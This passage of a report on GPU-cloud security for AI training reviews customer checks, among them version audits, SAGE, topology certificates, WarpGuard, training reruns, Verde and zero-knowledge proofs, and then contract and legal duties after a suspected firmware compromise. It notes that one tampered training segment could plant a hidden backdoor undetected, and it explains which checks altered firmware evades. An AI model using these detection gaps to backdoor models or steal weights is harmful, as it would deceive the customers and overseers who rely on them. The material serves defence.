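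It is unclear whether any other neocloud offers confidential computing for training on a full eight-GPU server, let alone a cluster. Lee and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure, one of the largest clouds, sells confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs. The software is also available to smaller companies, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers, which bring the protection to Kubernetes, list eight-GPU support for the H100. A provider could therefore build a protected service for one server now, but training across many servers would still have to use the slow route through the processors.

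## What can a customer check for itself?

A customer can investigate, without relying on the provider, whether the machine is what the provider says it is and whether it carried out the training computation correctly. Each question needs its own answer, because a genuine B200 can run altered firmware and a substituted GPU can do every calculation correctly. The customer's own tests can find outdated software, identify a GPU model and catch some wrong results, but they are poor at revealing altered firmware.

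### Auditing versions from inside the server

The easiest check is to run `cmax audit security`, which takes a few minutes. The command is part of a free command-line tool published by Nanos and colleagues, and it works on bare metal, virtual machines, containers and managed clusters. It compares the versions of drivers, container software and some firmware, including ConnectX network card firmware, with a list of minimum safe versions that the team updates daily from public security bulletins. For anything out of date, it gives the version to install and a link to the bulletin.

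The tool also tests directly for the container flaw that the team exploited at several providers. It starts a harmless container that tries to run a file with root privileges on the host. If the file runs, the provider hasn't fixed the flaw, regardless of the version numbers.

Like any version inventory, the audit can miss altered firmware. It also can't check parts hidden from the customer, such as the BMC beneath a virtual machine.

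A bare-metal customer can also check by hand whether the server's private link to the DPU is open. If it is, a device named `/dev/rshim0` appears on the server when NVIDIA's RShim driver is loaded. The previous customer may have had the same link, so the current one should then ask when the provider last reimaged the DPU.

### Timing a program on the GPU

Software-only attestation tries to detect tampering without a secret key in the GPU. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues built such a test for the A100 in *SAGE* (2022). It runs a program that keeps the whole GPU busy, so an attacker can't add work without causing a delay.

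A checking program runs on the same server in an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area of the processor that the customer can attest remotely. It sends the GPU a test program and unpredictable numbers. The test program uses the numbers to compute a checksum over its own code while occupying all 108 of the A100's processing units. The enclave computes the same checksum and accepts the GPU's answer only if it is correct and on time. The test program then checks the customer's GPU program and starts it.

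In the main experiment, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average. The researchers set the limit at 0.4964 seconds, which about 0.5% of honest runs would exceed. When they added one instruction to the 428 in the program, the minimum time rose to 0.4966 seconds. The test detected the change, but by a margin of only 0.2 milliseconds.

One run of the checksum doesn't cover all the code. The researchers put the chance that it never reads a particular memory location at about 8%. Three runs with fresh random numbers would reduce this to about one in 1,800. A stronger version, which rewrites part of its own code as it runs, used only 75% of the GPU's peak performance, which left an attacker some spare time.

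Ivanov and colleagues assume that the GPU's hardware, its driver, the processor's firmware and the SGX enclave are sound. The customer also has to know the GPU's exact model and clock speed, because a faster GPU could do extra work within the time limit. SAGE checks the program running on the GPU, not the firmware beneath it. Malicious firmware might cause a delay if it used processing time during the test, but not if it stayed idle until the test ended.

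### Identifying a GPU by its memory timing

A newer method, from Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, identifies the hardware without a manufacturer's key or administrator rights. A GPU contains many processing units called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and the time an SM takes to read data depends on where the data is on the chip. The customer's program times reads from each SM to different parts of memory, which produces a grid of measurements:

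L(*s*, *r*) = time for SM *s* to read memory region *r*

The program then summarises the grid and puts hashes of the summary, its own code and its settings into a small certificate. The customer can compare later measurements with this record, and someone else can check the certificate without a GPU.

Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs. A cycle is one tick of the GPU's clock.

| GPU | SMs | Main result |
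|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | One undivided memory system |
| H200 | 132 | Two halves of 66 SMs; reads between them take 31 cycles longer |
| B200 | 148 | Two joined chips of 74 SMs; reads between them take 30 cycles longer |
| RTX 5090 | 170 | Pattern stays stable over six hours at full load |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 188 | Pattern differs from the RTX 5090's |

Over the six hours, the timings on the RTX 5090 typically varied by only 0.09 cycles, so the 30-cycle gap on the B200 is easy to see. A customer could use this to catch a provider that charged for B200s and supplied H200s.

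The evidence that the method can recognise an individual GPU is much weaker. The method told the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 apart with 100% accuracy, but these are different products, and counting their SMs would also distinguish them. A training cluster may have thousands of GPUs of the same model. Alpay and Alpay didn't test two GPUs of the same model and rely on earlier research for the claim that the method can tell them apart, so a customer can't be sure that the certificate would reveal a swap of one B200 for another.

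The certificate can also include evidence of the server's location. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, which limits how far away the server can be:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200,000 km/s

A round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, for example, means the server is within 79 kilometres of the measuring point. Alpay and Alpay used measurements from 168 points around the world to place the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and rule out all 11 false locations they tried. A provider can delay a reply but can't make it arrive faster than the signal travels, so only a short round trip is good evidence.

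A provider could also place a relay at the claimed site and forward the work to a GPU elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay argue that the GPU's timing pattern would expose this. But their network test timed an ordinary connection rather than a reply from the GPU, so a relay might still pass both tests.

Alpay and Alpay state that the certificate does not prove firmware integrity and that a provider can refuse to run the test. They consider manufacturer-backed attestation stronger where it is available.

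### Following a GPU program as it runs

A genuine GPU program can still run the wrong code after it starts. If it accepts more input than it has room for, the excess can overwrite the address of the code it should run next. A check at loading time wouldn't detect this, because the program file hasn't changed.

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect when a GPU program departs from its permitted paths. It first maps every permitted jump between blocks of the program's code. It then records the path the program takes as it runs, and a separate verifier checks that record for jumps that aren't on the map. GPU threads run in groups of 32, called warps, so one record can usually cover a whole group. WarpGuard also records which GPU program the CPU launched and from which point in the CPU's code, because an attacker could substitute one genuine GPU program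 for another.

The researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, reproduced a known attack of this kind on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, and WarpGuard detected it. But eight AI models ran 15.5 to 120 times slower when WarpGuard recorded every block of code, and 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when it recorded only functions.

All eight tests used finished models rather than training runs. Lindenmeier and colleagues also exclude GPU programs that software generates during a run, and PyTorch, a common training framework, sometimes generates such programs. WarpGuard might detect an attack like GPUBreach, which changed a branch in NVIDIA's maths library, but only if the altered branch led somewhere the map didn't allow.

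| Check | What it can show | Could it reveal altered firmware? |
|---|---|---|
| Version audit | Outdated software and firmware | Only if the altered firmware reports an unexpected version |
| SAGE | Whether a GPU program is unmodified when it starts | No, unless the firmware happens to delay the test |
| Topology certificate | The GPU's model, and perhaps its identity and rough location | No |
| WarpGuard | Whether a GPU program left its permitted paths | No, because it trusts the operating system and drivers |

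### Rerunning parts of the training

A customer can check the computation most directly by repeating some of it on another machine. During the run, the customer saves checkpoints and records the order of the training data, the random seeds and the software versions. It then picks two checkpoints, loads the first on the other machine, repeats the training steps between them and compares the result with the second.

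The customer should store a hash of each checkpoint outside the provider's control and, after the run, randomly choose which segments to check. Otherwise, an attacker could replace the checkpoints later or tamper only with segments that won't be checked.

If a fraction *f* of the segments has been altered and the customer independently rechecks *k* segments, the chance of catching at least one altered segment is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*, the same formula as for sampling servers.

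Suppose a run has 30,000 segments and the customer reruns 300 of them as a check, which adds about 1% to the computation. If an attacker altered 1% of the segments, the chance of catching at least one is about 95%. If the attacker altered only one segment, the chance is about 1%. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the customer would have to rerun 28,500 segments, nearly the whole run.

A single altered segment could plant a hidden behaviour in the model, although later training might weaken it. Every segment after the altered one would pass, because each correctly continues from the altered weights.

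Storage also limits the number of segments. At 574 gigabytes per checkpoint, the size estimated earlier for a model with 41 billion parameters, 30,000 checkpoints would take about 17 petabytes. The customer could save only 300 checkpoints and use longer segments, but this wouldn't improve the chance of catching a single alteration. That chance is roughly the share of the run that the customer repeats, however long the segments are.

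Rechecking a result on the same compromised machine may not reveal an error, because altered firmware could produce the same wrong result twice. A second machine from the same provider may have the same problem. Using another provider reduces this risk, but the manufacturer could have shipped hardware with the same malicious change to both providers.

### Why two honest runs can disagree

Computers round the results of floating-point calculations, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100 because each sum rounds down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

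A GPU divides large sums among thousands of threads, and different GPU models may combine the parts in different orders, which can change how the result is rounded. Each training step starts from the weights produced by the last one, so a tiny difference can spread through the model. Two runs of the same training job may therefore produce checkpoints with different hashes, even if both were carried out honestly.

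The customer could accept differences below a small limit, but an attacker could then hide a change that stays below it. If the limit is too strict, runs that nobody tampered with will fail the check.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem with RepOps, a software library that makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order. On an A100, training a Llama model with about one billion parameters took 67% longer with RepOps. Fine-tuning one with eight billion took 126% longer. RepOps supports only one GPU per run and only 32-bit numbers, while large training jobs use many GPUs and usually smaller number formats.

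An alternative, published by Srivastava and colleagues in 2024, calculates at higher precision and records how the first machine rounded borderline results so that the second can round them the same way. According to Arun and colleagues, this makes training GPT-2 take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. It also produces 18 megabytes of rounding records per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, or 1.8 terabytes over 100,000 steps.

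Even when honest machines match exactly, a mismatch isn't proof of an attack, because a chip with silent data corruption would cause one too.

### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

A customer that pays a provider to run the training doesn't control the records. Proof-of-learning, proposed in 2021, requires the provider to save checkpoints during training and hand them over as evidence. The customer then reruns the segments in which the weights changed most, assuming that honest training usually changes them only slightly.

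This takes less work than random sampling, but an attacker who knows the rule can keep each false change small, so the customer would end up checking honest segments instead. Arun and colleagues cite 2023 research demonstrating many practical attacks on these methods and conclude that they may suit only low-value work.

They make the same criticism of a related method, proof-of-training-data, which tests whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the data the provider says it just used. Memorisation is evidence that the model saw the data, but not that every calculation was correct.

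### Verde: letting two providers check each other

In Verde, the customer gives the same training job to two or more providers. If their final checkpoints match, the customer accepts the result. If they differ, the customer can act as referee without repeating the training:

1. Each provider sends hashes of its saved checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differs.
2. The providers rerun the training between the last matching pair and the first differing pair, saving checkpoints more often. They repeat this until they reach the single step where their results diverged.
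3. Each provider sends hashes of the operations in that step, such as its matrix multiplications, and the referee finds the first difference.
4. The referee checks the records for that operation and, if necessary, recalculates it to see which provider was wrong.

For example, in a run of 100,000 steps with 20 checkpoints per round, each provider would rerun 5,000 steps, then 250, then 13, which is about 5% of the original work. Recalculating one operation takes roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the whole model, so the referee doesn't need a cluster.

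Verde guarantees the right result if at least one provider is honest and all the honest machines calculate exactly the same way. If both providers have the same altered firmware and return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute to resolve. Arun and colleagues warn that providers using the same third-party data centre could share a fault. A customer would therefore need to know who owns the machines and the building, which resellers may not make clear.

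Verde also needs two providers, which, with the 67% slowdown from RepOps, would together use about 3.3 times the computing time of one ordinary run. Because RepOps works on only one GPU per run, a customer can't yet use Verde for cluster training.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs, such as the weights or training data. The customer can verify the proof on its own computer in seconds or less, so it doesn't have to trust the machine that produced the proof. If firmware changed the calculation, the machine shouldn't be able to produce a valid proof of the original one.

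The difficulty is producing the proof, which Arun and colleagues estimate takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compare several earlier systems with their own. The table also includes *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which covers only LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

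| System | Model | What it proves | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues' system | 1,000 parameters | A complete training run | 10 minutes, plus about an hour to commit to the inputs |
| Confidential-DPproof | 41,000 parameters | A complete run with a privacy guarantee | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | 3.5 million parameters | One training step | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen | 10.1 million parameters | One training step | 882 seconds |
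| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | A language model with LoRA | One fine-tuning step | 17 to 31 seconds, depending on the size of the added part |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | One evaluation of a finished model | 131 seconds |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 100,000 training steps one after another would take about 2.8 years, even for a model thousands of times smaller than a current large language model. Proving LoRA fine-tuning is closer to practical use. At 16.8 seconds a step, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours.

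In zkLLMPoT, the trainer commits to a finished checkpoint, which prevents it from changing the weights later. An auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model performs on them. Despite the method's name, this doesn't prove that training was correct. The 131 seconds covers a text of 512 tokens and excludes the initial commitment, which would take roughly half an hour for a model this large. Liang and colleagues estimated the total by adding up measurements of individual operations on artificial data, rather than by timing a complete proof of a real model.

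This kind of proof is more useful to an outside auditor than to a customer that already has the weights, because the customer can download the checkpoint and run the same tests on a machine it trusts, at far lower cost. Either approach could miss a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a rare phrase.

### Copied weights

None of these tests can detect that someone has copied the weights. Copying doesn't change the calculation, so every rerun segment would match and every proof would be valid. The customer can monitor what its own operating system sends over the network, but not what a compromised DPU does with an unencrypted checkpoint afterwards.

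## Who must act, tell and pay when a compromise is suspected?

When a check fails, the customer has to decide whether to trust its training run, but the provider holds most of the evidence. Standard contracts give the customer little right to see that evidence, and they make compensation for a lost run unlikely.

### A hypothetical case: one bad measurement on day 20

Suppose a start-up is training a model on 64 rented bare-metal servers, each with eight B200 GPUs, and attests every GPU whenever the job restarts. All 512 pass on day 12, but on day 20, after an ordinary crash, one returns a measurement that doesn't match its reference value. The cause may be harmless, like Google Cloud's fault at index 9, but the start-up has to act before it knows what the cause is.

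| Step | Who can carry it out | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the server | Customer removes it from the job; provider disconnects its management networks | Customer has job logs; provider has network records |
| Preserve evidence | Both | Customer has the signed report; provider has BMC logs, access records and the flash chips |
| Replace the server | Provider | Provider knows the replacement's history; customer can attest it |
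| Tell other customers | Provider | Provider has the rental records |
| Ask the manufacturer | Usually the provider, which has the support contract | Manufacturer has the source code and the meaning of each measurement |
| Decide about checkpoints | Customer | Customer has the checkpoints and their hashes |

The start-up can drop the server from the job at once. It should also replace any credentials stored on it, because an attacker could use copies of them elsewhere. Only the provider can disconnect the BMC and the DPU, and it should leave the server powered on at first to preserve the contents of memory.

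A provider that suspects a compromise may not be free to suspend service on its own. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, a bare-metal contract signed in May 2025 and filed with the US securities regulator, lets CoreWeave suspend service only for listed reasons, such as a court order or an agreed outage. A suspected compromise isn't listed, although OpenAI can request a suspension. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, however, lets CoreWeave limit service at its own discretion to protect its network or hardware.

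To preserve evidence, the start-up saves the failed report, the nonce, the GPU's certificates and the server's logs. The provider copies the BMC's logs and the flash memory. Both should record a hash of each copy so that neither can dispute the copies later. A copy of the server's memory might also help, but it could contain the start-up's weights, so the start-up should decide who may examine it.

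Routine procedures can destroy this evidence. Under NVIDIA's SEC21 requirement, providers must wipe drives and memory when they replace hardware, and CoreWeave promises OpenAI a "zero retention policy" for customer data. The start-up should therefore ask the provider in writing to quarantine the server without wiping it, and should attest the replacement server before putting any data on it.

Previous users of the suspect server may have lost data to the same attacker, or one of them may have installed the firmware. The start-up can't warn them because it doesn't know who they are. CoreWeave's agreement with Meta bars it from telling anyone else, including vendors, about a security incident without Meta's written approval, unless the law requires disclosure. If the suspect server had held Meta's data, a warning to NVIDIA or the server's next customer might have to wait for Meta's consent.

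The provider would normally contact the server maker, which may pass the question to NVIDIA. NVIDIA can explain what the unexpected measurement covers and whether a known fault could cause it. If the provider returns the GPU for repair before getting an answer, it should keep the flash copy and the serial number, because it will get a different GPU back.

Meanwhile, the start-up can keep training from the latest checkpoint on clean servers, as long as it leaves the day-12 checkpoint untouched. If the cause proves harmless, the start-up has lost little. If the firmware was altered, it can return to day 12 and repeat the work since then. Passing the check on day 12 is evidence only about that moment, so a cautious customer might discard the earlier work as well. Rerunning only a sample of the steps after day 12 would cost less but be less conclusive.

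### What the contracts promise

The agreements with OpenAI and Meta show what very large customers can negotiate. The start-up would get terms closer to those in CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) and Nebius's standard services agreement (2025).

| Term | CoreWeave, public terms | CoreWeave with OpenAI | CoreWeave with Meta | Nebius, standard agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security warranty | None | Will follow the agreed security standards | Will not "materially decrease" security | None |
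| Notice to the customer | "Promptly and without undue delay" | Without undue delay; exact deadline redacted | Immediately; latest deadline redacted | No general duty in the main agreement |
| Access to evidence | Customer can audit logs and configuration records in a dispute | CoreWeave must preserve records and cooperate | CoreWeave must supply information about the incident | No matching right for the customer |
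| Liability cap | Payments over 12 months | Redacted, with a separate cap for security breaches | Redacted, with a separate cap for security breaches | Fees over 12 months |
| Indirect losses | Excluded | Excluded, with exceptions | Excluded, including business interruption | Excluded, including lost data and use |

The filings leave out the security standards, so outsiders can't tell whether the standards mention firmware. Nebius also has a large contract with Microsoft, but it describes the contract's service levels and liability limits only as "customary".

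An unexpected measurement may not trigger the notice clauses. The OpenAI agreement defines a security incident as unauthorised access to, or loss of, confidential information, or unauthorised access to a subcontractor's facilities. Altered firmware with no sign of data theft may fall outside that definition. A customer could avoid a dispute over this if the contract required the provider to report and investigate failed attestations.

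OpenAI and CoreWeave must each notify the other of incidents. OpenAI must tell CoreWeave of an incident affecting CoreWeave's systems within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. CoreWeave then leads the investigation of its own systems, while OpenAI leads the investigation of the environment it runs on them. CoreWeave would probably lead if the incident involved a server's firmware.

OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave allows it to test CoreWeave's systems for vulnerabilities, but it must hand over the results, most of which become CoreWeave's confidential information. The agreement also generally forbids OpenAI to disassemble or reverse-engineer those systems. OpenAI could therefore record a failed measurement but might need permission to disassemble the firmware that caused it or to send its findings to the manufacturer.

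Nebius' standard agreement requires a customer whose actions lead to a compromise of the platform to supply logs and comply with a forensic investigation. It doesn't place the same duties on Nebius when Nebius is at fault. A customer who cancels in response to an incident should save its evidence first, because Nebius deletes customer data within 72 hours of termination.

CoreWeave's two large contracts, with OpenAI and Meta, treat stolen weights differently. Under the OpenAI contract, CoreWeave accepts liability beyond the cap for breaching confidentiality, but a breach of the security standards falls under the separate cap. If an attacker stole weights through neglected firmware, the companies could dispute which provision applied. Under the Meta agreement, a security breach does not count as a breach of confidentiality, which resolves the question in CoreWeave's favour.

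### Credits, caps and the cost of a lost run

Service credits compensate customers for downtime, so they may not cover a server that stays online while running altered firmware. DigitalOcean promises 99.5% monthly uptime for each virtual GPU server, but counts a server as down only when it has no external connectivity. Under its public terms, CoreWeave counts lost connectivity or disk access as downtime, and its uptime targets are 99.9% for services spread over several regions and 99% for those in a single region.

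Suppose that the start-up in the hypothetical case pays $3 per GPU-hour and the provider takes the suspect server offline for three days to investigate. Nebius' *Service Level for Compute Cloud*, an older document for virtual machines, gave a credit of 30% when monthly uptime fell below 95%. Applied to this one server, that would be:

credit = 30% × 8 GPUs × 720 hours × $3 = $5,184

The lost work costs much more:

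| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Credit for one server offline for three days | $5,184 |
| Rent for the eight days since the last passing check | $294,912 |
| Rent for all 20 days | $737,280 |
| Liability cap after a year at this size | About $13.3 million |

The credit covers less than 1% of the rent for the whole 20 days. The start-up also has to claim it, and under CoreWeave's public terms it would have ten days to do so. NVIDIA lets customers use DGX Cloud credits only towards a future order, so they are of little use to a customer who wants to leave.

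After a year, the cap is far higher than the lost rent, so it isn't the main obstacle in this example. To recover anything beyond a credit, the start-up would first have to show that the provider was liable, which is hard under standard terms that offer no security warranty and exclude indirect losses. Nebius also makes service credits the only remedy for poor performance.

The cap matters more when an attacker steals the model. If the weights were worth $100 million, a cap of $13.3 million would cover about 13% of the loss. A new customer could recover even less, because CoreWeave's public terms base the cap on what the customer has already paid, and CoreWeave bills on-demand customers at the end of each month. If those terms are read literally, an on-demand start-up on day 20 of its first month could have a cap of zero.

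### How firmware flaws reach providers

Researchers usually report firmware flaws privately to the manufacturer, which prepares a fix and then publishes a security bulletin. Providers need to follow these bulletins to know which flaws to fix. Even providers in NVIDIA's advance-notice programme have to follow bulletins from the server maker and every other supplier.

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws. According to Nanos and colleagues, NVIDIA, AMD and Intel run them, while Dell and Supermicro accept reports and publish BMC advisories but pay nothing. The only neocloud Nanos and colleagues know of with a paid programme is Together. Other neoclouds offer at most a contact address, so someone who discovers that a provider's servers keep altered firmware between customers has little financial reason to report it.

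Disputes over bounty rules can also discourage researchers. Nanos and colleagues report that AMD changed its rules retroactively, denied a researcher $10,000, and insisted on 124 days of secrecy instead of the usual 90.

AI may make advance notice less useful. If one researcher can find a flaw with an AI model, others using the same model can probably find it too, before the manufacturer publishes anything. So far this concern rests mostly on reasoning rather than data. Nanos and colleagues found no clear effect of AI in most of the vulnerability statistics they examined.

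Flaws in a cloud provider's own systems are less likely to become public. Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* reports that providers do not fully disclose flaws that customers don't have to fix themselves. Without a public identifier, such a flaw can't go on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. Nobody has a systematic way to check whether other providers have the same problem, either. A neocloud could therefore fix a faulty reset process without telling the customers who had used the affected servers.

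A busy cluster may not get a fix until weeks after the flaw is published. Many providers patch monthly, so a bulletin that appears the day after an update may wait a month for the next one. If the customer then takes the two weeks that NVIDIA's requirements allow for handing back a server, the flaw can remain for about 44 days. A provider can move faster in an emergency. For example, CoreWeave must give OpenAI at least five business days' notice of planned maintenance, but only 24 hours' notice of critical work.

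CoreWeave itself argues that 30 days is too slow when attackers can exploit a flaw within hours. It advises customers to ask any provider how long it takes to patch a flaw after disclosure, but gives no figure of its own for firmware.

### Which laws require a report?

The main European laws apply to different companies and mostly require them to report serious incidents to the authorities. None requires a provider to check the firmware on a rented server.

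| Law | Whom it binds | Would the start-up's failed check trigger a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturers selling digital products in the EU | Only if it exposed an exploited flaw or a severe incident affecting the product's security |
| NIS2 (EU) | Most medium-sized and large cloud and data centre providers serving the EU | Only if the incident was significant |
| DORA (EU) | Banks, insurers and other financial companies | No, because the start-up isn't a financial company |
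| CIRCIA (US) | Companies in critical sectors, once the final rule takes effect | Not before then |

The Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect in December 2027, but its reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 under the text adopted in 2024. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours to a national cybersecurity response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also inform affected users. For firmware, the affected user is probably the provider that bought the server, so the customer renting it may depend on the provider to pass on the news.

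From December 2027, new products will also have to protect their programs and settings from unauthorised changes and to report any corruption. This requirement covers how manufacturers design equipment and doesn't oblige providers to read the reports.

Each member state applies the NIS2 directive through national law. Providers must manage their security risks and report significant incidents to the authorities, with an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. Where appropriate, they must also tell customers about incidents likely to disrupt their service. The directive's list of security measures includes incident handling and supply-chain security but not firmware checks, so a customer who wants those should put them in the contract. Nebius leaves its customers to judge whether its security measures meet their own legal obligations.

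DORA has applied since January 2025. According to IBM's summary, it requires a first report on a serious incident within four hours of classifying it and no later than 24 hours, an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first, and a final report within another month. The financial company makes these reports but needs the provider's help, so DORA requires the company's cloud contracts to include assistance during incidents and, for critical or important functions, rights to inspect and audit the provider. A bank could have those rights over the same servers that the start-up rents without them.

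Nebius' *Digital Operational Resilience Act* states that Nebius counts as a technology supplier under DORA and that an independent auditor has assessed its compliance with DORA and NIS2. The assessment doesn't show that the auditor examined any firmware.

A 2022 US law, CIRCIA, will require companies in critical sectors to report major incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The requirement takes effect only through a final rule, which CISA had delayed to May 2026, according to a March 2026 Atlantic Council account. A provider needs to confirm whether the rule has taken effect and whether it covers GPU clouds.

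Listed companies have a separate duty to investors. Rules adopted in 2023 require a US company such as CoreWeave to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. One suspect server would rarely be material to a company of that size.

Another US law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats with each other or the government. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then extended it only through September 2026. If Congress doesn't extend it again, providers will have less legal protection when they warn competitors about altered firmware.
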